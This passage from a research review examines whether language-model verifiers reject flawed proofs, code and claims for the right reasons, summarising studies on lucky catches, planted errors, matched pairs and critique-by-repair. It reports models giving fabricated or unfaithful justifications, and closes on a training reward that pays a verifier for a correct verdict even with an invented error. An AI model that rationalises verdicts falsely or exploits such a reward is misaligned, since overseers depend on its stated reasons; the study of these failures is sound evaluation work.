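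The same problem appeared in science questions even when Recchia and colleagues gave a model both a correct and a flawed solution to each question, labelled as such, and asked it to describe the first error. Its description matched the recorded error in 93% of 95 problems from TheoremQA, which covers mathematics, science and finance, but in only 74% of 191 GPQA questions. The experts who prepared the GPQA solutions were told to give each one a clear first error. Some of the disagreements were probably the model's fault, but Recchia and colleagues also attribute them to real ambiguity about where an error lies. A verifier graded against one expert's description may therefore score well below 100% even if every objection it raises is sound.

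## How much reported results change when reasons are checked

Researchers can score the same responses with and without checking the verifier's reasons if they have expert notes and a judge to compare the reasons with those notes. Kong and colleagues did this for 11 models on their 888 proofs. Checking the reasons lowered the average catch-rate score by 12.3 points, from 57.5 to 45.2. Average balanced F1 fell by only 9.0 points because half of it depends on correct proofs, where checking the reasons barely changes the score.

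### Proofs: lower scores in nearly the same order

The table shows seven of the models. "High" and "xhigh" are settings for how much GPT-5.5 reasons before it answers.

| Verifier | Catch rate, verdict only | Catch-rate score with reasons | Balanced F1, verdict only | Balanced F1 with reasons |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 (xhigh) | 73.3 | 55.1 | 76.0 | 64.9 |
| GPT-5.5 (high) | 73.8 | 53.6 | 76.0 | 63.6 |
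| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 70.6 | 55.8 | 74.1 | 65.1 |
| GLM-5.2 | 66.9 | 51.5 | 73.9 | 63.3 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 49.0 | 39.1 | 64.4 | 55.2 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 38.7 | 32.0 | 55.0 | 47.9 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 37.9 | 35.0 | 54.4 | 51.0 |

Checking reasons changed the scores much more than the ranking. By balanced F1, DeepSeek-V4-Pro moved from third to first and Claude Opus 4.8 from eleventh to ninth. The other nine models kept their relative order, apart from two broken ties. DeepSeek's new lead is the 0.2-point gap mentioned earlier, which means little.

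The choice of proofs affects the ranking more. Kong and colleagues also report reason-checked scores for 91 proofs of harder problems, at the level of doctoral qualifying exams. GLM-5.2 leads on these with a balanced F1 of 68.1. GPT-5.5 (xhigh) scores 58.0, below Claude Opus 4.8's 63.3, because it rejected nearly half of the correct proofs.

Even when reasons were checked, the models lost far more points on average by accepting wrong proofs (42.5) than by rejecting them for poor reasons (12.3). In 51 of the 112 wrong proofs that GPT-5.5 (xhigh) accepted, the missed defect was an unjustified logical leap, often the word "clearly" in place of an argument. Yet the same model rejected many valid proofs for omitting routine steps. It had trouble telling harmless gaps from fatal ones, and checking its reasons for rejecting wrong proofs reveals only part of that problem.

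Claude Opus 4.8's small drop may be misleading. Accepting a correct proof scores 1 and rejecting it scores 0, so reasons should not affect the score on correct proofs, but Claude's score on them fell from 96.4 to 93.8. A likely cause is that the judge infers the verdict mainly from the verifier's list of errors. If Claude listed a small issue but still accepted the proof, the judge may have counted a rejection. On wrong proofs, the same misreading would raise Claude's score and offset some of the points it lost for poor reasons.

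### How many rejections were poorly matched

Kong and colleagues give a rejected wrong proof a grade of 1, 0.75 or 0.5, depending on how well the verifier's reasons match the notes. Because of this partial credit, a drop in the score does not give the number of lucky catches. If the published score is the mean of these grades, which is the natural reading of their scoring rule, it sets an upper limit on how many rejections earned only 0.5.

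Let *m* be the average grade of a rejected wrong proof, which is the catch-rate score with reasons divided by the verdict-only catch rate. For GPT-5.5 (xhigh), *m* is 55.1/73.3, or 0.75. Let *q* be the share of rejections that earned 0.5. Each of these loses half a point and each rejection graded 0.75 loses a quarter, so the share graded 0.75 must be 4(1 − *m*) − 2*q*. The remaining share, *q* + 4*m* − 3, earned full marks. Neither share can be negative, so *q* must satisfy

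max(0, 3 − 4*m*) ≤ *q* ≤ 2(1 − *m*)

| Verifier | Average grade per rejection | Possible share of poorly matched rejections |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 (xhigh) | 0.75 | 0–50% |
| GPT-5.5 (high) | 0.73 | 9–55% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 0.79 | 0–42% |
| GLM-5.2 | 0.77 | 0–46% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.80 | 0–40% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 0.83 | 0–35% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.92 | 0–15% |

The two ends of the range for GPT-5.5 (xhigh) are the cases described earlier, in which it finds the fatal error every time or only half the time. GPT-5.5 (high) is the only one of the 11 models whose score implies that some rejections were poorly matched. Claude's range is the narrowest but also the least reliable, because its verdicts may have been misread.

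This group includes any lucky catches as well as rejections with a partly valid reason, so its upper limits also apply to lucky catches if the experts' notes are complete. The highest limit is 55%. This is well below the figure for GPT-4o-mini on GPQA, where about three quarters of catches were lucky, although the task and the grading rule were different.

Some of the lost points may have come from extra objections, which can keep a verifier from getting full marks even when it finds the fatal error. GPT-5.5 raises objections readily, so it may have found many of the fatal errors but lost points for its other objections.

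These limits assume that the score is a mean. If the score instead counted a rejection as a success when its grade was at least 0.75 and as a failure otherwise, the drop would measure poor matches directly, and they would make up 25% of GPT-5.5 (xhigh)'s rejections.

The partial credit also makes it unclear which verifier is better at finding errors. If poorly matched rejections received no credit, the balanced F1 could be from 50 to 65 for GPT-5.5 (xhigh) and from 54 to 65 for DeepSeek-V4-Pro.

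### Vulnerable code: wrong reasons behind 30% of correct verdicts

Vulnerability detection is a second test, because a verdict of "vulnerable" is equivalent to a rejection and the patch that later fixed the code is good evidence of the real error. Three studies from 2026 compared models' explanations with the patch or used a similar check, and their results were very different.

Lu, Zhao and colleagues, whose scoring rule was described earlier, tested ten models on 114 vulnerable functions and their patched versions. They supplied related code, such as the functions that call the one under review. They used a basic prompt and a second prompt that also named the type of vulnerability to look for. The models gave 2,394 correct verdicts, but GPT-5, acting as judge, judged the reasoning wrong in 725 of them (30.3%). The share was 34.6% with the basic prompt and 26.1% with the second, which gives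 away part of the answer by naming the type.

The 30.3% is a share of all 2,394 correct verdicts. These must include some correct acceptances of patched code, because ten models, two prompts and 114 vulnerable functions allow at most 2,280 catches. Wrong reasons were probably more common among catches alone. With the basic prompt, Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model, flagged over 80% of the vulnerable functions but gave the right cause for fewer than 10%, so at least seven in eight of its catches were lucky.

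Stronger models also had this problem. Grok-4 gave 128 correct verdicts with the basic prompt, but its reasoning was wrong in 39 of them. Its verdict-only F1 was around 60–65%, which implies 75 to 93 catches. If all 39 were catches, 42–52% of its catches were lucky.

The judge's mistakes explain little of this. Two of the researchers checked 400 of GPT-5's decisions and found that 9% of its "mismatch" labels and 1.5% of its "match" labels were wrong. Correcting for those error rates would lower the share of the 2,394 correct verdicts with wrong reasoning from 30.3% to about 28.6%. The reference diagnoses also seem sound. GPT-5 wrote most of them from patches, bug reports and developers' discussions, and two of the researchers independently reached the same root cause in all 100 cases they sampled.

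Even for Grok-4 and DeepSeek-R1, fewer than 30% of pairs had correct reasoning on both the vulnerable function and its patched version. Lu, Zhao and colleagues infer that a model which identifies a vulnerability fails to understand the patch more than 70% of the time. The result doesn't support this, because the remaining pairs include those where the model never identified the vulnerability.

Most of the ten models are now old, and none could search the rest of the software project. Claude Code and Codex, two coding agents that could, reached F1 scores of 78.5% and 81.4% in an exploratory test when their reasons were also checked. The best of the ten models scored about 29% to 50% on the main test. The comparison is rough, but it suggests that some of the wrong explanations came from missing context.

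### Flaws behind right and wrong verdicts

Hu, Ahir and colleagues (2026), in *Correct Verdicts, Flawed Reasoning*, tested newer models in two ways. First, two security experts read the explanations that four models wrote for 64 pairs of vulnerable and patched functions. Each vulnerable function had a *use-after-free* error, in which a program uses memory it has already released.

GPT-5.6-sol classified 59% of the functions correctly and wrongly flagged 38% of the patched ones, which implies that it flagged about 56% of the vulnerable ones. But it named the correct vulnerability type for only 13% of the vulnerable functions, or fewer than a quarter of those it flagged. The same calculation puts this share at 23% for GPT-5.5, 20% for Claude Sonnet 5 and 5% for Gemma 4.

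These shares probably understate the number of genuine detections, because comparing type names is a crude way to test an explanation. For example, a timing fault can cause a use-after-free error, and a reviewer might name the timing fault instead. But naming differences are unlikely to explain the whole gap. The four models also flagged between 38% and 74% of the patched functions, and Gemma 4 flagged patched functions more often than vulnerable ones.

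The paper's abstract reports that about 60% of correct verdicts came with fabricated or unverifiable claims. The published table supports a figure that high only for Claude Sonnet 5. That model cited outside knowledge, such as earlier vulnerability reports, in 44% of its responses, and 61% of those claims were wrong. Another measure found vague claims in 34% of its responses. Together, these faults could affect at most about 61% of its responses, assuming none had both. The same calculation gives between 19% and 28% for the other three models. The table also covers all responses, not only those with correct verdicts.

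The second test used an automatic auditor called VERA. A model first fills in a structured record with four parts:

1. The relevant variables and memory operations.
2. The changes of state along each path through the code, such as a block of memory going from "allocated" to "freed".
3. An assessment for each type of vulnerability.
4. The verdict.

VERA then checks the record for eight kinds of flaw. Ordinary programs run most of these checks, such as looking for an operation that appears in the record but not in the code, and language models handle those that depend on meaning. Hu and colleagues ran VERA on records from six models and compared flaw rates for right and wrong verdicts.

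| Flaw in the record | Right verdicts | Wrong verdicts |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong list of variables or operations | 51% | 48% |
| Reference to an undeclared path | 23% | 22% |
| Missing steps | 31% | 31% |
| Incorrect or misordered change of state | 39% | 39% |
| Verdict inconsistent with the record | 64% | 59% |

Hu and colleagues conclude that models are often right for the wrong reasons. The nearly equal rates could also mean that many of these flaws have little effect on the verdict. A model can leave an operation out of its record and still identify the real vulnerability. In the comparison with other judges, VERA found at least one error in 91% or more of the records. Because nearly every record fails this check, it can do little to separate good verdicts from bad ones.

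VERA also never compares the record with the known vulnerability, so its flaw rates don't measure how often catches are lucky. A consistent record could pass even if it describes an error on the wrong line, and a record that identifies the real error could fail because of a slip elsewhere. The flaw rates do show that a correct verdict is weak evidence of a careful analysis.

### What holistic judges miss

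VERA's results also raise doubts about the common practice of having a language model judge an explanation as a whole. Hu and colleagues tested such "holistic" judges, using GPT-4.1, DeepSeek-V3 and Mistral Large, and report that these judges missed 86.8% of the errors VERA found.

In one example, Claude Sonnet 5 recorded that a pointer was set to null and then used in the next step, but reported that no null-pointer error existed. VERA detected the contradiction mechanically, while a holistic judge praised the analysis for tracing all the relevant states.

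The 86.8% figure has three weaknesses. It depends on VERA's findings being correct. It probably counts each kind of flaw separately, since the published agreement figures imply that the judges found no flaw in at most 59–78% of the flawed records. According to the experiment's description, the holistic judges also read free-form explanations, not the structured records that VERA checked, so some of the "missed" errors may exist only in the records.

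A comparison of two sets of instructions is more convincing because both were applied to the same explanations. When Hu and colleagues told the judges to look for each kind of flaw in turn, instead of giving an overall opinion, the share of explanations judged to have missing steps rose from about 10% to between 76% and 97%. The two versions of each judge disagreed about whether there was any error in 57–76% of explanations. A reported rate of flawed reasoning can therefore depend as much on the judge's instructions as on the verifier.

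Hu and colleagues tested VERA itself by planting errors in records. VERA found every invalid path reference, out-of-order state change and inconsistent verdict, with few or no false alarms, but only 53–68% of missing or invented variables and operations. Its language-model parts were unreliable, finding 17–47% of the planted errors with GPT-4.1. This test shows which errors VERA can detect, but not how often such errors lead to a wrong diagnosis.

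### Nearly full marks from a human reader

Lira, Fonseca and colleagues (2026), in *Vulnerability Detection with Interprocedural Context in Multiple Languages*, found the opposite. They asked four inexpensive models to find vulnerabilities in C, C++ and Python, and one person graded 986 of the models' explanations. An explanation got full marks for correctness if it gave the vulnerability's correct type, location and root cause. A second mark for completeness also required a way to exploit the vulnerability or a suggested repair.

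Claude Haiku 4.5 received full marks on both measures for 235 of 251 explanations (93.6%), and on correctness alone for 96.8%. Across all four models, 94% of explanations received full marks for correctness and about 4% received zero. If these grades are accurate, lucky catches were rare.

The study included only vulnerable functions, so a model that called everything vulnerable would have had perfect accuracy. Claude Haiku 4.5 flagged 97.6% of the functions when it saw each one on its own, but the study could not measure how many safe functions it would also have flagged. Flagging everything would not explain the high marks for its explanations, because a model can answer "vulnerable" every time without identifying the type, location and cause of each vulnerability.

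GPT-4.1 Mini flagged only 75.6% of the vulnerable functions, but its explanations got full marks for correctness on 91.2% of the sample. An explanation of why a vulnerable function is safe should have scored zero. The gap suggests that either the sample contained an unusually large share of the functions the model had flagged, or the reader gave full marks to some explanations that reached the wrong conclusion. Only one reader graded the explanations, so there is no second set of grades to compare.

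### Why the three studies disagree

| Study | Code examined | What the explanation had to match | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lu, Zhao and colleagues | Vulnerable and patched functions, with related code | A written diagnosis, compared by GPT-5 | Wrong reasoning behind 30.3% of correct verdicts |
| Hu and colleagues (VERA) | Vulnerable and patched functions | The code and the rest of the model's own record | Similar flaw rates for right and wrong verdicts |
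| Lira and colleagues | Vulnerable functions only, shown on their own | The known type, affected lines and patch, compared by one person | Full marks for 93.6% of Claude Haiku 4.5's explanations |

Hu and colleagues' audit is the easiest to reconcile with the others because VERA measures something different. An explanation could name the right vulnerability and get full marks from Lira and colleagues' reader, but still fail one of VERA's checks.

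The other two studies are harder to reconcile. Lu, Zhao and colleagues took some of their code from ReposVul, the dataset that Lira and colleagues used for all of theirs, so the kind of vulnerability is unlikely to be the only cause of the difference. The two studies' rules for a correct explanation, as written, are about equally strict. Including patched code doesn't explain the gap either, since wrong reasons were probably more common among the vulnerable functions alone.

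The amount of code may explain part of the difference between the two studies. Lira and colleagues graded only explanations of single functions, while Lu, Zhao and colleagues also gave the models callers, called functions and shared variables, which gave them more places to look for a fault. Extra code hurt some models in Lira and colleagues' tests too. GPT-4.1 Mini's catch rate on C code fell from 75.6% to 51.0% when they added the functions that the target calls.

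The choice of models also matters. Lu, Zhao and colleagues' average includes GPT-3.5 and several small open models, although Grok-4's 30.5% shows that weak models are not the whole explanation. Memorization may also matter. The vulnerabilities and their patches are public, so a model that recognized a known case could give the right type and cause without analyzing the code. Lira and colleagues could not rule this out. Hu and colleagues added some cases from after the models' training and found no significant difference in flaw rates, but their test did not measure whether models named the real vulnerability.

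Lu, Zhao and colleagues' study has the best design of the three for estimating how often a catch is lucky. It compares each explanation with a diagnosis of the real error, and people checked both the diagnoses and the judge. But its average should not be applied to current models. Hu and colleagues' expert reading of newer models' output suggests that the problem continues, but only for one type of vulnerability that is often difficult to see in a single function. A direct test would have several people grade the same current models on the same functions, without knowing which model wrote each explanation.

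### Reasons that a program can check

Software can check formal proofs without a judge. *Assessing LLM Program Reasoning through Equivalence Proofs* (2026) required models to support their reasoning about program equivalence with such proofs. Checking them revealed differences that were not visible in answer accuracy, as well as false claims that the models themselves had accepted.

Across 1,000 evaluations, 56.4% of the models' first proofs were correct. When the models could revise their proofs using the checker's error messages, the figure rose to 79.7%.

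In 159 cases, the first proof reached the required conclusion but contained an invalid step. After feedback, the models produced an accepted proof in 125 of those cases, so some of the initial failures may have been slips in writing a formal proof rather than misunderstandings of the program. A strict check of this kind can therefore reject a sound idea, although a lenient judge can accept a bad reason.

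## Detecting incidental rejection without reading the reasons

A reason can be true, and even formally proved, without being what led a verifier to reject a solution. Some researchers therefore take a third view, that written reasons are weak evidence of how a verifier reached its verdict and that its behaviour is stronger evidence. They change the solution, or something shown alongside it, and see whether the verdict changes.

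### Evidence that stated reasons can mislead

Much of the evidence comes from experiments in which researchers add a hint to a question and check whether the model says it used it. *Knowledge Knows, Verbalization Tells* (2026) recounts that Chen and colleagues found in 2025 that reasoning models rarely mentioned the hints that had influenced their answers. In 2026, Mirtaheri and Belkin used probes, which are simple classifiers that read a model's internal activity, to predict whether a model would use the hint. The probes made this prediction before the model had written any reasoning, and they were as accurate as a language model that had read the whole chain of thought. This suggests, but doesn't prove, that the model had partly settled on its answer before it began to explain it. The models in these experiments were answering questions rather than judging solutions, so the findings may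 not apply to verifiers.

In *Faithful or Fabricated?*, Tapwal, Kumar and Maple (2026) had model judges compare two summaries of a document, one written by a language model and one by an older program that extracts sentences. They kept the summaries fixed and changed only the labels, which gave the true sources, swapped the sources, or showed a credible-looking badge that carried no information. The judges' choices and explanations both shifted toward the labels. Both were much steadier when the judges had to write notes with quotations first and then score the summaries from those notes alone.

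An explanation that changes with a label may still be true, since two different comments on a summary can both be correct. But a verifier's explanation can make its verdict look better or worse founded than it was. A verifier might reject a proof because it is long, then find the real error while writing its reasons. Another might reject an answer after a sound recalculation, then name the wrong step as the error. Reason matching would wrongly count the first as a genuine detection and the second as a lucky rejection.

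### The guessing correction

The simplest behavioural test is the guessing correction used earlier, which needs only the catch rate, *R*, and the false-rejection rate, *a*. If a verifier recognizes a share *d* of the wrong solutions and rejects the rest as often as correct ones, then

*R* = *d* + (1 − *d*)*a*

and solving for *d* gives

*d* = (*R* − *a*) / (1 − *a*)

The numerator is Youden's *J*. Teachers use the same formula to correct multiple-choice exams for guessing, with *a* as the chance of guessing the right option.

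This formula produced the earlier estimate of about 42 informed rejections in GPT-4o-mini's baseline run on GPQA, compared with the 19 that GPT-5-mini credited. It gives about 56 under the closed-world prompt, compared with 24 credited, and about 29 under the open-world prompt, compared with 14 credited.

On GPQA, the estimate of 42 comes from so few solutions that its 95% interval runs from about 19 to 66, so the gap could be due to chance. On AIME, the interval around the estimate of 101 runs from about 80 to 122, far above the 30 rejections that GPT-5-mini credited, so sampling error is not the whole explanation. Another possible cause is that the model rejected solutions to hard problems more readily.

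### Rejection by solving the problem again

A verifier can determine that a solution is wrong without locating the error, as Verifier C does in the $50 example. Another verifier might ignore the steps, solve the problem itself and reject any solution with a different answer. If it solves 90% of problems correctly, it rejects 10% of correct solutions and at least 90% of wrong ones. The guessing correction then gives a *d* of at least 89%, even though the verifier has located no errors. Under strict reason matching, all of these catches would count as lucky.

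This kind of verifier is a good filter for problems it can solve. It doesn't help with harder problems, or with proofs of a stated result, which have no final answer to compare. It also accepts bad reasoning that ends in the right answer.

Sun, Yeo and colleagues (2026), in *An Enigma of Artificial Reason*, designed a test based on that last weakness. They introduced flaws into correct solutions to mathematics problems while leaving the final answer unchanged. They shuffled the steps, deleted an essential step, replaced the argument with a circular one, or removed a necessary premise from the problem. Models then graded each solution from 0 to 3, and any grade below 3 counted as noticing the flaw.

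| Model | Flawed solutions with an unchanged answer that it marked down |
|---|---|
| o1 | 25.2% |
| GPT-5 | 51.6% |
| Claude Fable 5 (best of nine) | 83.4% |

Each of the nine models solved at least 94.7% of the original problems and marked down at least 97.4% of the solutions in which both the reasoning and the answer were wrong. On a benchmark made only of solutions with wrong answers, all nine would therefore have seemed nearly perfect at finding errors.

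The models' written reasoning suggests why they missed the flaws. They often solved the problem first, confirmed that the answers agreed, and then overlooked the flaw or invented a justification for it. One circular solution based its answer of 20 trucks on a made-up "Principle of Quantifiable Equilibrium". GPT 6 Astra gave the solution full marks and credited it with an equation it didn't contain. A language model sorted the reasoning into these patterns, but it agreed with human readers only 74% of the time, so the classification is rough.

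Sun and colleagues also tested open-weight models in a way that doesn't depend on what the models wrote. They replaced the internal activity produced by a correct final answer with the activity produced by a wrong one. Many verdicts flipped, which is direct evidence that the answer influenced the judgement of the reasoning.

Some of the misses may reflect leniency, since a grader can reasonably think a missing step is too obvious to write out. Human graders did little better than chance on solutions with a deleted step. Overall, though, the 195 adults in the study graded 74.5% of the flawed solutions correctly, not far below the 80.8% of grade-school problems they solved.

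Re-solving the problem doesn't explain everything verifiers do. Pandit and colleagues had three models check their own solutions to olympiad problems, step by step. On most problems, a model judged a larger share of the steps correctly than it had written correctly. If it had only repeated its earlier work, it would probably have repeated many of its errors. However, the comparison is biased toward checking, because a yes-or-no judgement can be right by chance.

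### Planted errors

Researchers can separate these habits more finely by planting different errors in the same correct solution. Taşaltı, Hüdaverdi and Semedo (2026) did this in *Does CoT-Pass@k Really Check the CoT?* to audit CoT-Pass@k, a published metric. Pass@k is the chance that at least one of *k* attempts reaches the right answer. CoT-Pass@k counts an attempt only if a language-model judge also approves its reasoning, so the metric is reliable only if the judge is.

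The experiment used 720 correct solutions to competition and school-exam problems in English, Turkish and Portuguese, and four copies of each, altered with simple text edits. Three open models, DeepSeek V4-Flash, Qwen3.6 and R1-distill, each judged every copy three times. R1-distill is the small model originally specified for the metric. The table shows the percentage of solutions that each judge accepted by majority vote.

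| Version of the solution | V4-Flash | Qwen3.6 | R1-distill |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited | 93 | 98 | 90 |
| One intermediate number changed | 93 | 98 | 92 |
| Last quarter of the reasoning deleted | 85 | 92 | 87 |
| Only the final answer changed | 18 | 34 | 71 |
| Answer changed wherever it appears | 25 | 54 | 62 |

Changing an intermediate number had no measurable effect on any judge's verdicts. The rejection rates of V4-Flash and Qwen3.6 rose sharply only when the final answer was wrong. For V4-Flash, the guessing correction gives a *d* of about 80% for solutions with only the final answer changed and zero for those with a changed intermediate number. A verifier's estimated ability to detect wrong solutions therefore depends heavily on which errors the test contains.

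Changing only the last number makes a solution contradict itself. A judge can notice the mismatch without doing any mathematics, and pointing it out would be a genuine detection because the mismatch is the planted error. Changing the answer everywhere removes the mismatch but adds more errors, so a judge that checked the mathematics should have accepted fewer solutions, but both V4-Flash and Qwen3.6 accepted more.

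V4-Flash ignored single wrong numbers but rejected about three quarters of the solutions in which the answer was changed everywhere, so it may have solved the problems itself. Qwen3.6 accepted 71% of these solutions when the wrong answer was within 1% of the right one, but only 26% when it was more than double the right one. Recalculating would expose either error, so some rejections may have depended on whether the answer looked plausible.

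The result for intermediate numbers is weaker evidence against the judges than it seems. Outside the school exams, the typical solution was 12,000 to 24,000 tokens (word fragments) long, and a changed number might be in a line that the rest of the argument never uses. Taşaltı and colleagues did not check by hand whether this happened. But the judges also ignored the changes in the much shorter school-exam solutions, which had less room for an irrelevant line.

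The judges did respond to some natural flaws, or at least to something other than the answer. Qwen3.6 approved only 62% of the right-answer solutions from an older generation of solvers, compared with 95% of those from the current generation. A test based on small slips may therefore understate a judge's ability to notice real flaws. The audit also included no flagship models, but it still supports the researchers' recommendation that anyone who proposes a judge should publish how it responds to planted errors, especially those that leave the answer unchanged.

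Two other studies help explain the judges' mistakes. *C2-Faith* (2026) inserted errors at known steps and found that judges were much worse at locating the faulty step than at recognizing that the reasoning was wrong. *LogicGraph* (2026) describes judges that silently supply missing premises. In its example, a solution drew a conclusion without citing the rule that permits it. A formal checker rejected the step, but the language-model judges accepted it, apparently because the conclusion made sense.

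### Claims that are mostly true

A *hard negative* is a wrong item built to look like a correct one. In their main experiments, Liu and colleagues used hard negatives to test whether verifiers check an entire scientific claim or only its most prominent part. Suppose a drug lowered blood pressure more than a placebo did, but only in patients over 60. The claim that the drug lowered blood pressure more than the placebo "in every age group" has a true main part and a false qualifier. A verifier that checks only whether the drug worked better than the placebo will accept the claim.

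The false claims in existing benchmarks usually get a prominent detail wrong, such as a number or the direction of a trend. A verifier that checks only the main part of a claim will reject those claims for the right reason, so even reason matching wouldn't reveal that the verifier skips the rest.

To build harder false claims, Liu and colleagues started from a true claim and had GPT-5-mini list facts that appear directly in the evidence, then relationships between those facts, then conclusions drawn from those relationships. They changed one relationship or conclusion and left the basic facts unchanged. One of the researchers checked each result by hand and kept about 85%. The table shows how often Gemini 3.0 Flash rejected the ordinary and the hard false claims.

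| Evidence | Ordinary false claims rejected | Hard false claims rejected | Drop in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clinical trials | 86.6% | 73.9% | 12.7 |
| Tables | 89.0% | 74.0% | 15.0 |
| Charts | 87.3% | 60.6% | 26.7 |

GPT-5.4's drops were between 2.0 and 5.4 points. With about 200 claims of each type, none of these is clearly larger than chance.

Liu and colleagues interpret the drop as a sign that models check only the most prominent part. But a verifier that checked every part would also do worse if the false part were harder to check. Liu and colleagues rewrote some ordinary false claims in longer, more formal language and found no effect, which rules out style as the cause. Another of their experiments suggests that difficulty matters. Giving models the relevant basic facts did not consistently improve accuracy, while spelling out the relationships helped, and supplying the conclusions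 brought accuracy on trials and tables close to its maximum. The models seem to have had trouble combining the facts, which is different from skipping the check.

Rejection rates on hard negatives should also be reported alongside the false-rejection rate. On charts, Claude Sonnet 4.5 rejected 83.1% of the hard claims, far more than Gemini, but it also rejected nearly half of the true ones. Correcting for guessing gives a *d* of 68% for Claude and 48% for Gemini, which still suggests a large difference in ability.

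That difference may come from the correction itself, which assumes that catches rise in a straight line with false rejections as a verifier becomes stricter. Real ROC curves usually bend. The signal detection measure *d*′, which assumes bell-shaped distributions of suspicion for true and false claims, is almost the same for the two models, at 1.02 for Claude and 0.96 for Gemini. This fits Liu and colleagues' finding that stricter prompts moved Gemini along a single ROC curve toward Claude. The guessing correction can therefore favor the stricter of two verifiers that are equally good at telling true claims from false ones.

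### Matched pairs

Another way to test a verifier is to give it a flawed solution and a repaired version of the same solution. It passes only if it rejects the first and accepts the second, so a verifier that always rejects or always accepts fails every pair.

In the $50 example, Verifier A, which found the error, and Verifier C, which solved the problem again, would both pass. Verifier B would fail if it applied its false objection consistently, because it would reject both versions.

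A pair of solutions with the same final answer can distinguish A from C. Suppose the flawed solution raises the price to $60, gives 20% of $50 as $12, and subtracts $12 to get $48. A would reject it, but C would accept it because the final answer is the expected one. The best pairs for detecting a verifier that rejects solutions by solving the problem again therefore differ in their reasoning but not in their answer.

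Security researchers already use pairs of vulnerable and patched code. In *Everything You Wanted to Know About LLM-based Vulnerability Detection*, Li, Xu and colleagues (2025) follow Ding and colleagues (2024) in sorting each pair into one of four outcomes. The notation below gives the result for the vulnerable version first, with 1 if the model flagged the code and 0 if it did not.

| Outcome | Vulnerable code | Patched code |
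|---|---|---|
| (1,0) | Flagged | Accepted |
| (1,1) | Flagged | Flagged |
| (0,0) | Accepted | Accepted |
| (0,1) | Accepted | Flagged |

In one of their examples, a length counter could overflow and make a program write past the end of a block of memory. GPT-4o called the function vulnerable, but only because another line assumed that its input was at least 12 bytes long. The patch did not change that line, so the same objection would apply to the patched code and produce the outcome (1,1). Comparing the verdicts on the two versions can thus expose a false objection without anyone reading it.

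The four outcomes also connect with the guessing correction. The catch rate *R* is the share of (1,0) pairs plus the share of (1,1) pairs, and the false-rejection rate *a* is the share of (1,1) pairs plus the share of (0,1) pairs. Subtracting gives

*R* − *a* = share of (1,0) − share of (0,1)

A verifier that tends to reject solutions to hard problems will reject both solutions in a hard pair, which adds to neither the (1,0) count nor the (0,1) count. Pairing therefore removes the bias from difficulty. The share of (1,0) pairs alone is harder to interpret, because a verifier that flips a coin for each solution will get 25% of pairs right.

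Pairs rule out only the cues that the two versions share. Shah, Kakade and Patel (2026), in *What Do LLM Judges Actually Verify?*, tested whether judges notice that an answer cites an outdated internet standard. They sometimes changed only the date in the question, so that the same citation was correct before the standard was replaced and wrong afterwards. In a pilot, this exposed an open model that flagged almost every old citation whatever the date. As another control, they used older standards that a newer document had amended but not replaced. They later found that replacements usually resembled the original text much more closely than amendments did, so judges could have used that resemblance instead of working out whether the old standard was still in force.

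The same study shows how changing the context can reveal what a verdict depends on. When Gemini 3.1 Pro saw only the texts, it caught 23 of 24 outdated citations. When Shah and colleagues added a record that wrongly listed the old documents as still in force, the model caught one. GPT-5.5's catches fell from 23 to 9. If a judge had relied mainly on the texts, its verdicts should have changed much less. These counts use a small part of the stated reason, since a catch required the judge to select "replaced" from a list of possible faults.

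When no matched pairs exist, researchers can compare a solver's own attempts at the same problem. Yue and Qu (2026), in *Diagnosing Sampled LLM Reasoning in Formal Geometry*, measure how often a verifier gives its highest score to a correct attempt. If two of 16 attempts are correct, a random ranking does this 12.5% of the time, so researchers have to calculate the chance level for each problem. Comparing attempts at the same problem controls for difficulty, but correct and incorrect attempts may still differ in length or style.

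Their test also defines "correct" by the final answer. In a separate audit of 195 attempts with the right answer, GPT-5.4 judged the reasoning sound in only 12. Ranking such attempts highly is little evidence of whether a verifier can check reasoning.

### Judging a critique by the repair

A critique can also be tested by its usefulness. Tang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *RealCritic*, asked models to criticize a solution and then correct it. The critique earns credit if the corrected solution reaches the right answer, so no one has to grade the explanation.

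Scoring critiques only by their verdicts can miss poor ones. Graduate students read critiques that Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct had written for CriticBench problems and found that 81.3% had the right verdict. Almost a third of those, or 26% of all the critiques, were still of poor quality because they either missed the real error in a wrong solution or claimed to find an error in a correct one.

A model can pass the repair test without identifying the error by writing a vague or false critique, ignoring the original solution, and solving the problem correctly from scratch. Verifier C would get full credit on the $50 problem. So would B if it made its false objection and then calculated $48 independently.

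Tang and colleagues tried to prevent this in two ways. Their prompt told the model to stop at the first error, copy the steps before it, and continue from a corrected version of the faulty step. They also designed a check in which a second model, Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, read each critique and disqualified it for either of two faults:

- The model solved the problem before criticizing the solution.
- The model identified an error but avoided correcting it and gave its own solution instead.

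Human experts reviewed 100 critiques and found that 98 followed the required format. Tang and colleagues therefore left the check out of their standard procedure.

Following the format doesn't prove that the critique led to the correction, because a model could solve the problem in hidden reasoning and then present the result as a repair. The check would not detect this. The check also requires a model to read the critique, which gives up part of the advantage of a behavioural test.

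The published results can't rule out this shortcut. In a test with only wrong solutions, Llama 3.1 70B corrected 85% of them on GSM8K's grade-school problems, 47% on MATH and 19% on olympiad problems. When it solved problems from the same sets directly, its accuracy was 93%, 65% and 31%. It corrected more solutions on the sets where it was better at solving problems, as one would expect whether it used its critique or started again.

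A stricter test would give the critique to a separate model that usually fails on the problem and compare that model's success rate with and without the critique. The critique would have to leave out the final answer and any worked solution, or the second model could copy them.

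## Whether right reasons matter for training, filtering and repair

Researchers who disagree about whether to score a verifier's reasons often have different uses in mind. Filtering requires only verdicts, but in repair, following a false objection may make a solution worse. It is less clear whether reasons matter for training, because rewarding good ones might also improve the verdicts.

### A loophole in the reward for verdicts

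Shao and colleagues first rewarded their proof verifier only for its score. Experts had graded each training proof 0, 0.5 or 1. If *s* is the experts' grade and *s*′ is the verifier's, the reward was

*R* = *R*_format × *R*_score, where *R*_score = 1 − |*s*′ − *s*|

*R*_format is 1 if the response contains a summary of problems and a score in the required form, and 0 otherwise. If a proof deserves a 0, a verifier that gives it 0 earns the full reward whether the fatal error it reports is real or invented.

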